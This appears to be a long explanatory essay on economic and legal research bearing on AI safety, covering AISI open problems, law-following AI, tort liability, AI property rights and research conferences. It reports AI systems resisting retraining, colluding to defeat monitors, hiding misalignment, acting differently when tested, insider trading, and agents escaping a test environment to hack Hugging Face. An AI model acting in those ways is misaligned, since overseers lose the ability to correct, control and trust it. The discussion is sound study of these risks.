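The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has turned ideas like these into a list of open problems. Its Alignment Project funds outside researchers. To find suitable questions, AISI sketches arguments for why an AI system would be safe, looks for gaps in them, and tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field. An economist can then work on the problem without being an expert on neural networks.

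One problem in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that when an employer does not know everything an employee could do, the best guarantee comes from paying a fixed share of output. Suppose the employer knows of one method that costs the employee $10 of effort and brings in $100. At a 30% share, the employee gains $30 − $10 = $20. The employee may know other methods, but will use one only if it gives a gain of at least $20. Any such method must bring in at least $67, so the employer is guaranteed at least $47 without knowing what the other methods are.

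The guarantee depends on the assumption that no method can seriously harm the employer. Suppose an effortless gamble has a 10% chance of bringing in $1,000 and a 90% chance of losing $10,000. If the employee's pay cannot fall below zero, the gamble pays the employee $30 on average, which is better than $20, but the employer loses about $8,900 on average. An advanced AI system may have equally harmful options that nobody has thought of, so UK AISI asks what arrangement would best balance the risk of harm against the system's usefulness.

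Economists normally take an agent's goals as given, but developers can change an AI system's goals through training. A system that knows this may behave strategically to avoid the change. UK AISI asks how that knowledge would affect debates between AI systems judged by a human. It also asks when a person can learn something useful from an AI known to be deceptive, for example by restricting the form of its messages.

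AI systems may also be able to collude more easily than people. Two programs that can read each other's code could each commit to cooperate if the other does, and people cannot make that promise as credibly. Such collusion could undermine some safety plans that use one AI system to monitor another. Economists would have to work out what makes two systems independent enough for this monitoring to work, and how to stop a monitor from colluding with the system it watches.

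These questions are precise enough for economists to work on, but academic career incentives may discourage them from doing so. The 2026 guide points out that economists like to study trade-offs, and that a model whose result is an existential catastrophe might be hard to publish.

### Designing AI systems to follow the law

Lawyers have proposed a more direct way around the enforcement problem, which is to design AI systems that obey the law even if they have no reason to fear a court. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to their users only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

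O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case about governments. A leader who wants to do something illegal needs officials to carry it out, and some may refuse because they fear prison or think it is wrong. AI agents that simply did as they were told, which the paper calls "AI henchmen", would remove this obstacle. Suing afterwards often fails because legal immunity protects many officials and the state itself.

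The proposal has become more practical because AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and 15 others, including Hadfield and O'Keefe, describes several ways to use law. The most obvious is to make systems follow legal rules. For example, an agent building a website would check whether it may copy the pictures it finds.

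Legal methods can also help a system interpret its other instructions. If a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous account and its instructions say only "respect privacy", it could consider similar cases and the instruction's purpose, as a judge would. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers a model for AI assistants that handle money. They would stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction was unclear.

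Kolt and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate source of rules than the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. In a democracy, voters can influence the law, and courts must give public reasons for their decisions. Law is also much more detailed, because judges have spent centuries applying it to real disputes, and legislatures keep it up to date.

O'Keefe made an earlier version of the proposal in *Law-Following AI 1*. A reader objected that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This is true if the AI follows the preferences of humanity as a whole. But O'Keefe is worried about an AI that follows its user's preferences, which will break a good law whenever the user wants it to.

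### Gaps, borders and unjust laws

Law is itself incomplete, because it doesn't cover many harmful or unkind acts and its wording is often ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues reply that they mean it only as a minimum standard, and that other kinds of alignment would have to supplement it. They add that the documents AI companies write are ambiguous too, and that lawyers have better methods for dealing with ambiguity. However, courts usually settle unclear cases after the event, while an AI agent has to decide before it acts. The agent could predict how a court would rule or consult a human lawyer, but consulting one often would make it much less useful.

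Laws also differ between countries. An American company's model might work for a user in Germany and affect somebody in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems up-to-date legal databases for each country, and rules for choosing which country's law to apply. Lawyers already have such rules, but the rules are complicated, and it is still unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law an AI system follows.

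The most serious objection is that laws can be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that harms a minority with little political power. An AI system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, so they suggest international human rights as a possible standard. Using that standard weakens their argument from legitimacy, because somebody has to decide when human rights override a law that a legislature has passed. Law-following AI has less of a problem here because it mainly requires agents to refuse illegal orders, which they can do without helping to enforce every law. But the designers still have to choose which laws to include.

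Obeying even a good law strictly can cause harm. People accept speed limits partly because drivers can break them in an emergency and the police don't catch everyone. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars and concludes that AI agents should probably not follow every law perfectly. For example, some data protection rules could become far more burdensome than legislators intended if machines applied them everywhere.

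There is also a technical objection from Hernandez Delgado (2025), who argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build lasting legal compliance into a system. Kolt and colleagues themselves cite studies in which AI systems concealed their misalignment. Developers can use law to decide how a system should behave, but they still need training methods that reliably produce that behavior.

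### What researchers have tested

Most tests of AI and law measure legal ability. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues. An agent needs this ability to follow the law, but an agent that knows the law well may still break it.

To measure compliance, researchers have to give an agent a task in which breaking the law would help, and watch what it does. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues in which an AI system working as a simulated stock trader engaged in insider trading. They also list newer tests, several of which cover only particular laws, such as the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act. They want broader tests in which agents act instead of just answering questions, and comparisons with people doing the same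 work. A system could pass such tests by obeying the law only when it suspects that someone is checking, a weakness that Chen and colleagues' model makes clear. Kolt and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes recognise safety tests.

Researchers have also compared how people and language models judge negligence. Human jurors give more weight to whether a precaution is common than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars think they should do the reverse. According to the workshop report, language models show the same pattern. This is a success only if AI should judge as jurors do, rather than as scholars think they should. Other comparisons found differences between models and people, some of which varied by model.

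In experiments that grew out of her work on norms, Hadfield and her co-authors found that people answer differently when asked whether a comment contains a threat and when asked whether it breaks a forum's rule against threats. A moderation system trained on answers to the factual question may therefore enforce the rule differently from how people would. Hadfield is also building a simulated world with a classification institution, a place where AI agents can find out which behaviour the group punishes. She aims to train agents to look for such a place in any new environment so that they learn to cooperate faster.

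*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment in the economics of delegation, reports evidence that people expect AI to choose as humans would, and as they themselves would. Its model shows how mistaken expectations can distort decisions about what to delegate. Someone who overestimates how closely an AI shares their preferences may delegate choices they should make themselves.

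OpenAI has already adopted part of the legal proposals, since its published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws. The idea that governments should use only AI agents that have passed a test of lawfulness is still a proposal, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's signalling scheme and Fudenberg and Liang's limits on information are still purely theoretical. Researchers could test the limits on information by secretly instructing some AI advisers to mislead the people they advise, and measuring how much harm those advisers cause when they control decisions about 1%, 13% or 25% of patients.

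## Liability and legal status: questions lawyers put on the agenda

Lawyers also study what should happen when an AI system causes harm, whatever rules its designers gave it. They ask who owed what duty to whom, who can prove a breach, and who can enforce the duty. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while its developer is testing it. The developer may have owed the hospital reasonable care. But the hospital has to show what the agent did and what the developer should have done differently, and most of the evidence is on the developer's machines. If the hospital decides not to sue, or the developer cannot pay, the duty gives the developer little reason to test more safely next time.

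In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to work out research questions about such problems. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) published the results as *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* on Lawfare, an American legal website. The participants agreed that AI would have major effects across society, but not on how large the effects would be or how soon they would come. They also agreed that its benefits came with a risk of large-scale harm to people's lives and freedom, and that lawyers had a distinctive role in reducing that risk. Lawyers know the principal-agent problem well and are used to writing rules for complex systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Few people who rejected these points would have gone to a workshop at an AI safety organisation, so the agreement is weak evidence of what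 legal scholars in general think.

The group's list has 64 questions, ten general and the rest divided among eleven fields. Many require no knowledge of machine learning. If the government shuts down a dangerous model in an emergency, must it compensate the owner? Would competing companies break antitrust law by agreeing to pause development? Does limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, affect whether companies deploy dangerous systems? The list also includes how to design liability for large-scale risks, who should pay when an AI system with no human user causes harm, and whether AI agents should be able to make contracts.

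Arbel and colleagues did not rank the questions, and they called the list a preliminary product of one small meeting. They offered scholars a place to discuss draft papers through a new Center for Law & AI Risk, and said the Center for AI Safety was interested in providing computing power.

### Why ordinary damages fail for catastrophes

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. In most American cases they have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, before a court awards compensation. The prospect of paying damages should make companies careful, because a company saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

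This reasoning fails for very large harms. Suppose a company's next AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion. But if the company can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removes the risk would save society an expected $1 billion, 20 times what the precaution costs, yet the company would lose $40 million by taking it. Courts cannot solve this by awarding more compensation afterward, because the company could not pay it, and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no functioning courts.

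In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios like this. Weil is a law professor whose research has mainly concerned climate change, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). AI risk resembles climate change in that a polluter also harms people who have no say in its decisions.

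In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes two changes to American law. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence. Courts already apply this rule to uncommon activities that are very risky even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Strict liability makes cases easier to win, but it does not change the calculation above, because the company still cannot pay more than $100 billion.

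The other change, to punitive damages, is meant to fix that. Courts sometimes award these on top of compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would use them in smaller cases to charge companies for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. The company in the example bears $10 million of a $1 billion expected cost, so $990 million goes uncharged. Suppose the same weaknesses in its system also have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. If a court would add $9.9 billion to the compensation for that accident, the company's expected liability rises by $990 million, which makes the $50 million precaution well worth taking.

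This only works if small accidents are common enough. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the court would have to award $990 billion to have the same effect, which is far more than the company has. Weil would also allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Correcting the refund rules after a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but improving containment after an agent escapes from a test environment might help prevent one.

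Weil accepts that companies could respond by preventing the small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. They would then avoid the damages, and everyone else would lose the warning that small accidents provide. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how far precautions against small accidents also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a typical precaution halves the number of small accidents but cuts the catastrophic risk by only 1%, the punitive damages should be small. Lawyers cannot estimate that relationship, so the proposal also raises a question for AI safety researchers, namely which minor failures have the same causes as major ones.

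### Proof, insurance and the competence of courts

Even developers struggle to understand their AI systems, which makes fault hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts can often determine fault without looking inside the system. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. That inference is easy because careful drivers are known to stop at red lights, but there is no equally clear standard for how a careful company trains a new kind of model. Strict liability removes the need for such a standard, though the victim still has to show whose system caused the harm.

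Punitive damages are harder to justify because a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has not happened. In the example, the right award is $9.9 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, $99 billion if it is 1 in 1,000, and $990 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and each side would hire experts whose estimates favored its case.

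Insurance could help somewhat. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's framework in which developers must carry more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. Insurers have a reason to demand precautions before covering accidents. But they normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. The potential losses are also too large to insure fully. If the company in the example bought another $100 billion of cover, the combined expected payout would still be only $20 million, or 2% of the expected harm. Weil therefore reserves punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

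The governance researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law can govern frontier AI only to a limited extent, and should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people. Liability also lets a company choose its own precautions, and the company usually knows its system better than a regulator does. But a court has to wait for an accident, and if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first, Weil's punitive damages never apply. Regulation is therefore necessary even if liability works as well as Weil hopes, because a regulator can inspect a system before anything goes wrong.

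### The case for letting AI systems own property

Peter Salib, one of the lawyers behind the Lawfare list, later worked with the philosopher Simon Goldstein on its question about contracts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue. The argument depends only on how AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious or deserve rights. It concerns systems that can plan strategically, have goals that differ at least partly from people's, and could either win or lose a conflict with humanity.

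Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law allows it to delete the old one. The system can't pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and courts will help the owner, which gives the system a reason to treat people in general as opponents. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because the other might recover and strike back. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with invented payoffs:

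| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if it attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it does not. The same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

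Several obvious legal remedies fail. Threatening to punish the AI achieves little, because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted is not credible, because people would gain by withdrawing it later, or by attacking early if they expected the AI to become stronger. The two sides also could not rely on a peace treaty, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

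Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each side gains 3 from every trade, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides do better by keeping the peace, as long as neither knows in advance which trade will be the last.

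For contracts to be useful, AI systems would also need to own what they earn and be able to sue anyone who deliberately damages them. Companies already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on voting, but they would not give AI systems the right to privacy or the right to improve or copy themselves, because each could help the systems gain power quickly or secretly.

Property would also give an AI system something to lose, since a court could make it pay damages. The law could make the system's rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

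### Would trade keep the peace?

The arithmetic is more fragile than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They assume that both sides value later gains as much as earlier ones, and write that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the previous one, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade beats a surprise attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06% per trade. The fall could be that small with billions of trades a year, but an AI that expected people to withdraw its rights soon would value future trades much less.

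Even when trade is worth more than conflict, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that giving AIs legal rights would also signal that people intend to cooperate.

Their weakest premise is that human work will stay valuable to AI systems. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by leaving a task to someone who gives up less to do it. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour would give up $500 of legal work to do it, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. As in Restrepo's model, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers so that its chips stay free for more valuable work.

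This works if the AI is short of chips, because people do not need AI chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for the same resource. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take control of the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, and a powerful AI could rob them instead. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is wasteful. If it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40%, so both would prefer a deal that gives them more than that. But if the AI has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% and people can expect 4%. The AI would then prefer a deal only if it left people with less than 24%, and they might accept as little as 4%. Such a deal could keep the peace while giving AI systems most of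 the world's wealth, which is close to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of the groups in these studies faced an opponent that might become far more capable within a few years.

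### AI agents as market participants

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, but real markets might contain millions of agents buying and selling for different owners. Gillian Hadfield, whose work on incomplete contracts influenced alignment research, and Andrew Koh examine such an economy in a chapter of the NBER volume. According to Agrawal and colleagues' summary, Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to process information much faster than people, coordinate perfectly and perhaps get around rules that lawmakers designed for human psychology. A cooling-off period, for instance, protects people who buy on impulse. An AI agent does not need that protection, but it could use the period to sign thousands of contracts and cancel those that turned out badly.

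Agents might also collude on a much larger scale than people can. Antitrust cases usually depend on proof that competitors agreed to fix prices, but pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without any agreement. A court would then struggle to decide who had broken the law. Hadfield and Koh also see benefits, since agents could let people organise work in ways that do not fit inside today's firms. They think contract law, market oversight and other institutions need to be fundamentally redesigned for an economy in which machines negotiate with each other.

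Collusion among AI agents would also weaken the case for giving them rights. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. If the agents acted together as a single seller, they might keep almost all the gain. If people got only 0.1 from each trade, they would need 50,000 trades to match the 5,000 they could get from a successful attack, so they would have less reason to respect the agents' rights.

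### California's case against OpenAI

A court in San Francisco now faces some of the questions on the Lawfare list. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its AI escaped from a test environment, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a whole community).

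California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

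The case bears on the question of who is responsible when an AI system causes harm without a human user, since Bonta does not allege that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment even though it knew they were dangerous. On this view, the agents' actions are part of the company's own conduct, so the court can decide the case without ruling on another Lawfare question, whether AI systems themselves should be liable.

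Proof depends largely on OpenAI's records. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Lawfare group had asked how much power the government has to investigate AI companies in criminal cases. This dispute raises a similar question in a civil case.

Others can take legal action even if the victim does not. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, but Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit has sued over the attack. An attorney general can also act for the public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which several states' attorneys general assert that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection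 and data privacy laws.

The break-in resembles the smaller cases in Weil's proposal, because better containment and monitoring might have prevented it and might also reduce the risk of something much worse. But California is seeking civil penalties, any profits from the allegedly unlawful practices, and an order that OpenAI change how it operates, rather than damages based on that larger risk. Hugging Face does not plan to sue, so a court may never award compensation to which it could add punitive damages. An order could improve safety more directly than damages, but the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires, the kind of technical judgment that critics doubt courts can make.

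Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT may be a better test of Weil's other proposal. National Law Review (2026) reports that the suit, filed in June, has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. The difference between these two claims could matter for OpenAI's argument that its rivals have the same problem. Anthropic has said that its models breached three companies' systems, and Meta has reported one such case. A company sued for negligence can defend itself by showing that its precautions were normal for the industry, although courts do not have to accept this. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if its precautions were normal.

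Lawsuits could also affect which risks companies choose to study. To show that the attack was foreseeable, Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If such research helps plaintiffs win, companies may do less of it or keep the results private. Strict liability would reduce this problem, since a company would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the danger. But its research could still count against it when a court decided on punitive damages.

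## Conferences, agenda papers and joint statements

At a conference, outsiders can influence what AI researchers study before something goes wrong, whereas lawsuits usually affect research afterwards. The organisers decide whom to invite and what the participants should take for granted. A few people then draft a document, others comment on it or sign it, and funders and journals decide whether to act on it. The invitations alone can determine which ideas are covered, as when Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas that no contributor was available to discuss in depth.

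Participants also decide what kind of research could answer a question. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI under the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes the conclusions of a subgroup that discussed the intelligence explosion. Its members were sceptical overall that one would happen, but they wanted researchers to define the idea better and distinguish several kinds. They expected technical work to show how likely it was. Economists have since used growth models to show that the likelihood also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

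### Puerto Rico, January 2015

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had started work on large-scale technological risks the year before, brought AI researchers and company founders to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet experts in economics, law and ethics and look for promising research directions. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Nine worked in AI research or at AI companies, including the three founders of DeepMind. The other two were Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, who was the only economist on a committee that included no lawyers.

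Economics and law were still two of the main programme's four themes, alongside the creation of human-level AI and the long-term future of AI. Each theme had an overview talk on the first morning and a three-hour session later. Brynjolfsson gave the economics overview, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave the one on law.

The economics session covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting unwanted effects on the labour market. The speakers were Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consulting firm McKinsey, and Michael Osborne of Oxford. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that sent many of its staff, Osborne presented research with Carl Frey on how automation would affect employment. Brynjolfsson and the economists Ajay Agrawal and Robin Hanson joined the panel discussion.

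The law session covered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, how to deal with criminal uses of AI, and what rules military and financial systems need. The three speakers were David Vladeck of Georgetown University, who had written about liability for driverless cars; Heather Roff Perkins, who had written about autonomous weapons; and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement. Calo sat on the panel with Google's general counsel, Kent Walker.

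The institute admitted no journalists, and participants needed permission to pass on what others had said. These rules make it easier for a company founder to admit doubts in front of competitors, but they also prevent outsiders from finding out who persuaded whom. The institute published files from most of the talks, but not the discussions. On two afternoons, participants had more than two hours for informal sessions on the beach.

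Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter and a list of research priorities, both drafted by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. Russell is a computer scientist, and Dewey was a research fellow on machine superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute. A footnote in the 23 January version of the list, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), thanks 17 people for their feedback, including Brynjolfsson, Calo, Manyika and Osborne. Economists and lawyers could therefore comment on the list, but none was among its three drafters.

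Part of the framing may also have come from the organisers. The conference programme says that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The priorities paper has the same joke, with 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, soon agreed to fund a $10 million grant programme for research on the list.

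### Economics now, computer science later

Russell and colleagues divided the priorities into short-term and long-term parts. The short-term part has separate sections on economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economics section covers labour-market forecasts, disruption in markets such as insurance, policies such as a basic income, and better measures than output per head. The law and ethics section covers liability for autonomous vehicles, ethical trade-offs, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the duties of computer scientists. The computer science section is divided into verification (whether a system meets its specification), validity (whether the specification was the right one), security, and control.

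The long-term part is about AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and it has only the four computer science headings. It contains no questions for economists or lawyers about who should own such AI, what governments could tax, or who should pay for the harm it causes.

The full text is less clear-cut than the headings. One of the "short-term" economic questions is what helps people flourish when they do not need to work, with the aristocrats of antiquity and today's citizens of Qatar as examples. That question would matter most if machines did nearly all the work, the situation Stevenson considered ten years later. The long-term part also uses ideas from other disciplines. Under "validity", Russell and colleagues write that nobody could yet build a whole body of law into an AI system's goals, and that a literal version would work badly because lawmakers expect people to interpret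 laws flexibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later based their alignment work on a similar observation about contracts. Under "control", Russell and colleagues suggest studying how a system's willingness to wait for rewards affects its tendency to acquire resources, which is close to a standard problem in economics.

Under these headings, the drafters list long-term problems for computer scientists but none for economists or lawyers as such. This does not prove that they thought economics would stop mattering once AI reached human level, because they also call the research interdisciplinary "by necessity", describe their lists as examples, and present the long-term work as an addition to the short-term work.

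The conference programme has a similar gap. The speakers in the session on the intelligence explosion were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference. The programme also names four panellists: Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. None of the eight was an economist or a lawyer, although at least one obvious candidate, Hanson, was at the conference. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe him as a professor of economics and a research associate at Bostrom's institute.

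This is weak evidence that anyone excluded economists from the subject. The programme lists these four after the word "include", so there may have been other panellists, and any economist in the audience could have spoken. The organisers also had little economic research to choose from. Nordhaus published his tests for a singularity that year, and the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones came later. But the programme is good evidence that the organisers asked economists to talk about the labour market.

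### Two meetings in 2017

The Future of Life Institute held another conference in 2017, at Asilomar in California. It produced 23 principles for AI, including one that the technology should benefit as many people as possible. Principles of this kind are easier to endorse than to investigate, because they do not specify what a researcher should measure or model.

That year the NBER also held its first conference on the economics of AI. Agrawal, who had been on the economics panel in Puerto Rico, edited the resulting book with Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, and they subtitled it *An Agenda*. Gans also set up a website to collect research on the subject (Cowen, 2017). A reader of Cowen's blog post mocked a meeting of people with "no actual practical knowledge" of AI.

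The economists partly avoided that problem by discussing technology that already existed. Agrawal and colleagues write that the book was mainly about narrow AI systems, which did one kind of task well. The exceptions included Aghion, Jones and Jones's paper on growth and a comment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said that computers would eventually do almost everything people could do. But most contributors did not have to consider what would happen to their own field if Kahneman was right.

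### Stanford, September 2025

Eight years later, the NBER organisers set that as the assignment. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek held the conference at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft. NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025) states that attendance was by invitation, as at other NBER conferences.

Brynjolfsson asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and gave Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" as his example. Agrawal and colleagues explain the phrase as millions of AI systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

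An economist who gives this scenario a 5% chance can take part on the same terms as one who gives it 95%, and participants don't have to spend the session arguing about dates. Expectations had also changed since 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in a 2024 draft of their research agenda that the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved from 2062 to 2032 in four years.

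The conference led to a volume of sixteen studies, which the editors arranged in five parts.

| Part of the volume | Studies | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 3 | Expert thinking on demand; bottlenecks in research; what official statistics miss |
| Markets and organisations | 4 | Market power; AI agents as buyers and sellers; the boundaries of firms; how firms reorganise |
| Work and well-being | 4 | Which workers can adapt; wages after AGI; purpose without work; AI that helps people make choices |
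| Knowledge and information | 3 | Markets and central planning; new scientific methods; the supply of original information |
| Policy | 2 | Taxes when labour income shrinks; spending to prevent catastrophe |

The assumption raised questions that few economists would otherwise have considered. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners do worse than markets because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig examine whether this argument still holds if AI can collect and process that knowledge. Central planning might then become the more efficient system, and who controlled the AI would matter a great deal.

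All sixteen groups of economists in the volume had to assume transformative AI, so the volume does not show that they expect it. The assumption came from the head of an AI company, though economists alone organised the meeting. In Puerto Rico, a committee of mostly AI researchers had asked economists about jobs. At Stanford, economists could ask whatever they liked about the economy, but they had to take the technology as given.

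Readers can follow more of the argument than they can for Puerto Rico. According to NBER, each paper was given 20 minutes for presentation, 10 for a discussant and 20 for questions. The volume includes the discussants' comments, among them Weinzierl's warning that governments may prepare too late and Marinescu's doubts about finding purpose in new roles.

### The nine challenges

The same three economists also wrote an agenda paper, which grew out of a workshop they held in March 2024, again at Asilomar. The 2024 draft has sixteen questions, such as what will limit growth and how AI might shift political power. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues name nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (how AI affects trade and power between countries), information flows, safety risks, human well-being, and transition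 dynamics (what happens on the way to an economy with transformative AI).

The 2015 priorities already included some of these subjects, such as income distribution and the well-being of people without work. But their economics section had no questions about innovation, decision-making power or relations between countries. The 2015 priorities covered safety in the computer science sections, while the 2024 draft includes the question of what economists can contribute to aligning AI with the preferences of society.

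The draft also lists things to measure, from the energy AI systems use to interest rates, which may change if investors expect AI to speed up growth. It warns against one popular measure, the share of human tasks that machines can do. People have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks they did in 1800, but they have since found new ones. A researcher using 80% automation as a threshold would therefore have to specify which year's tasks to count.

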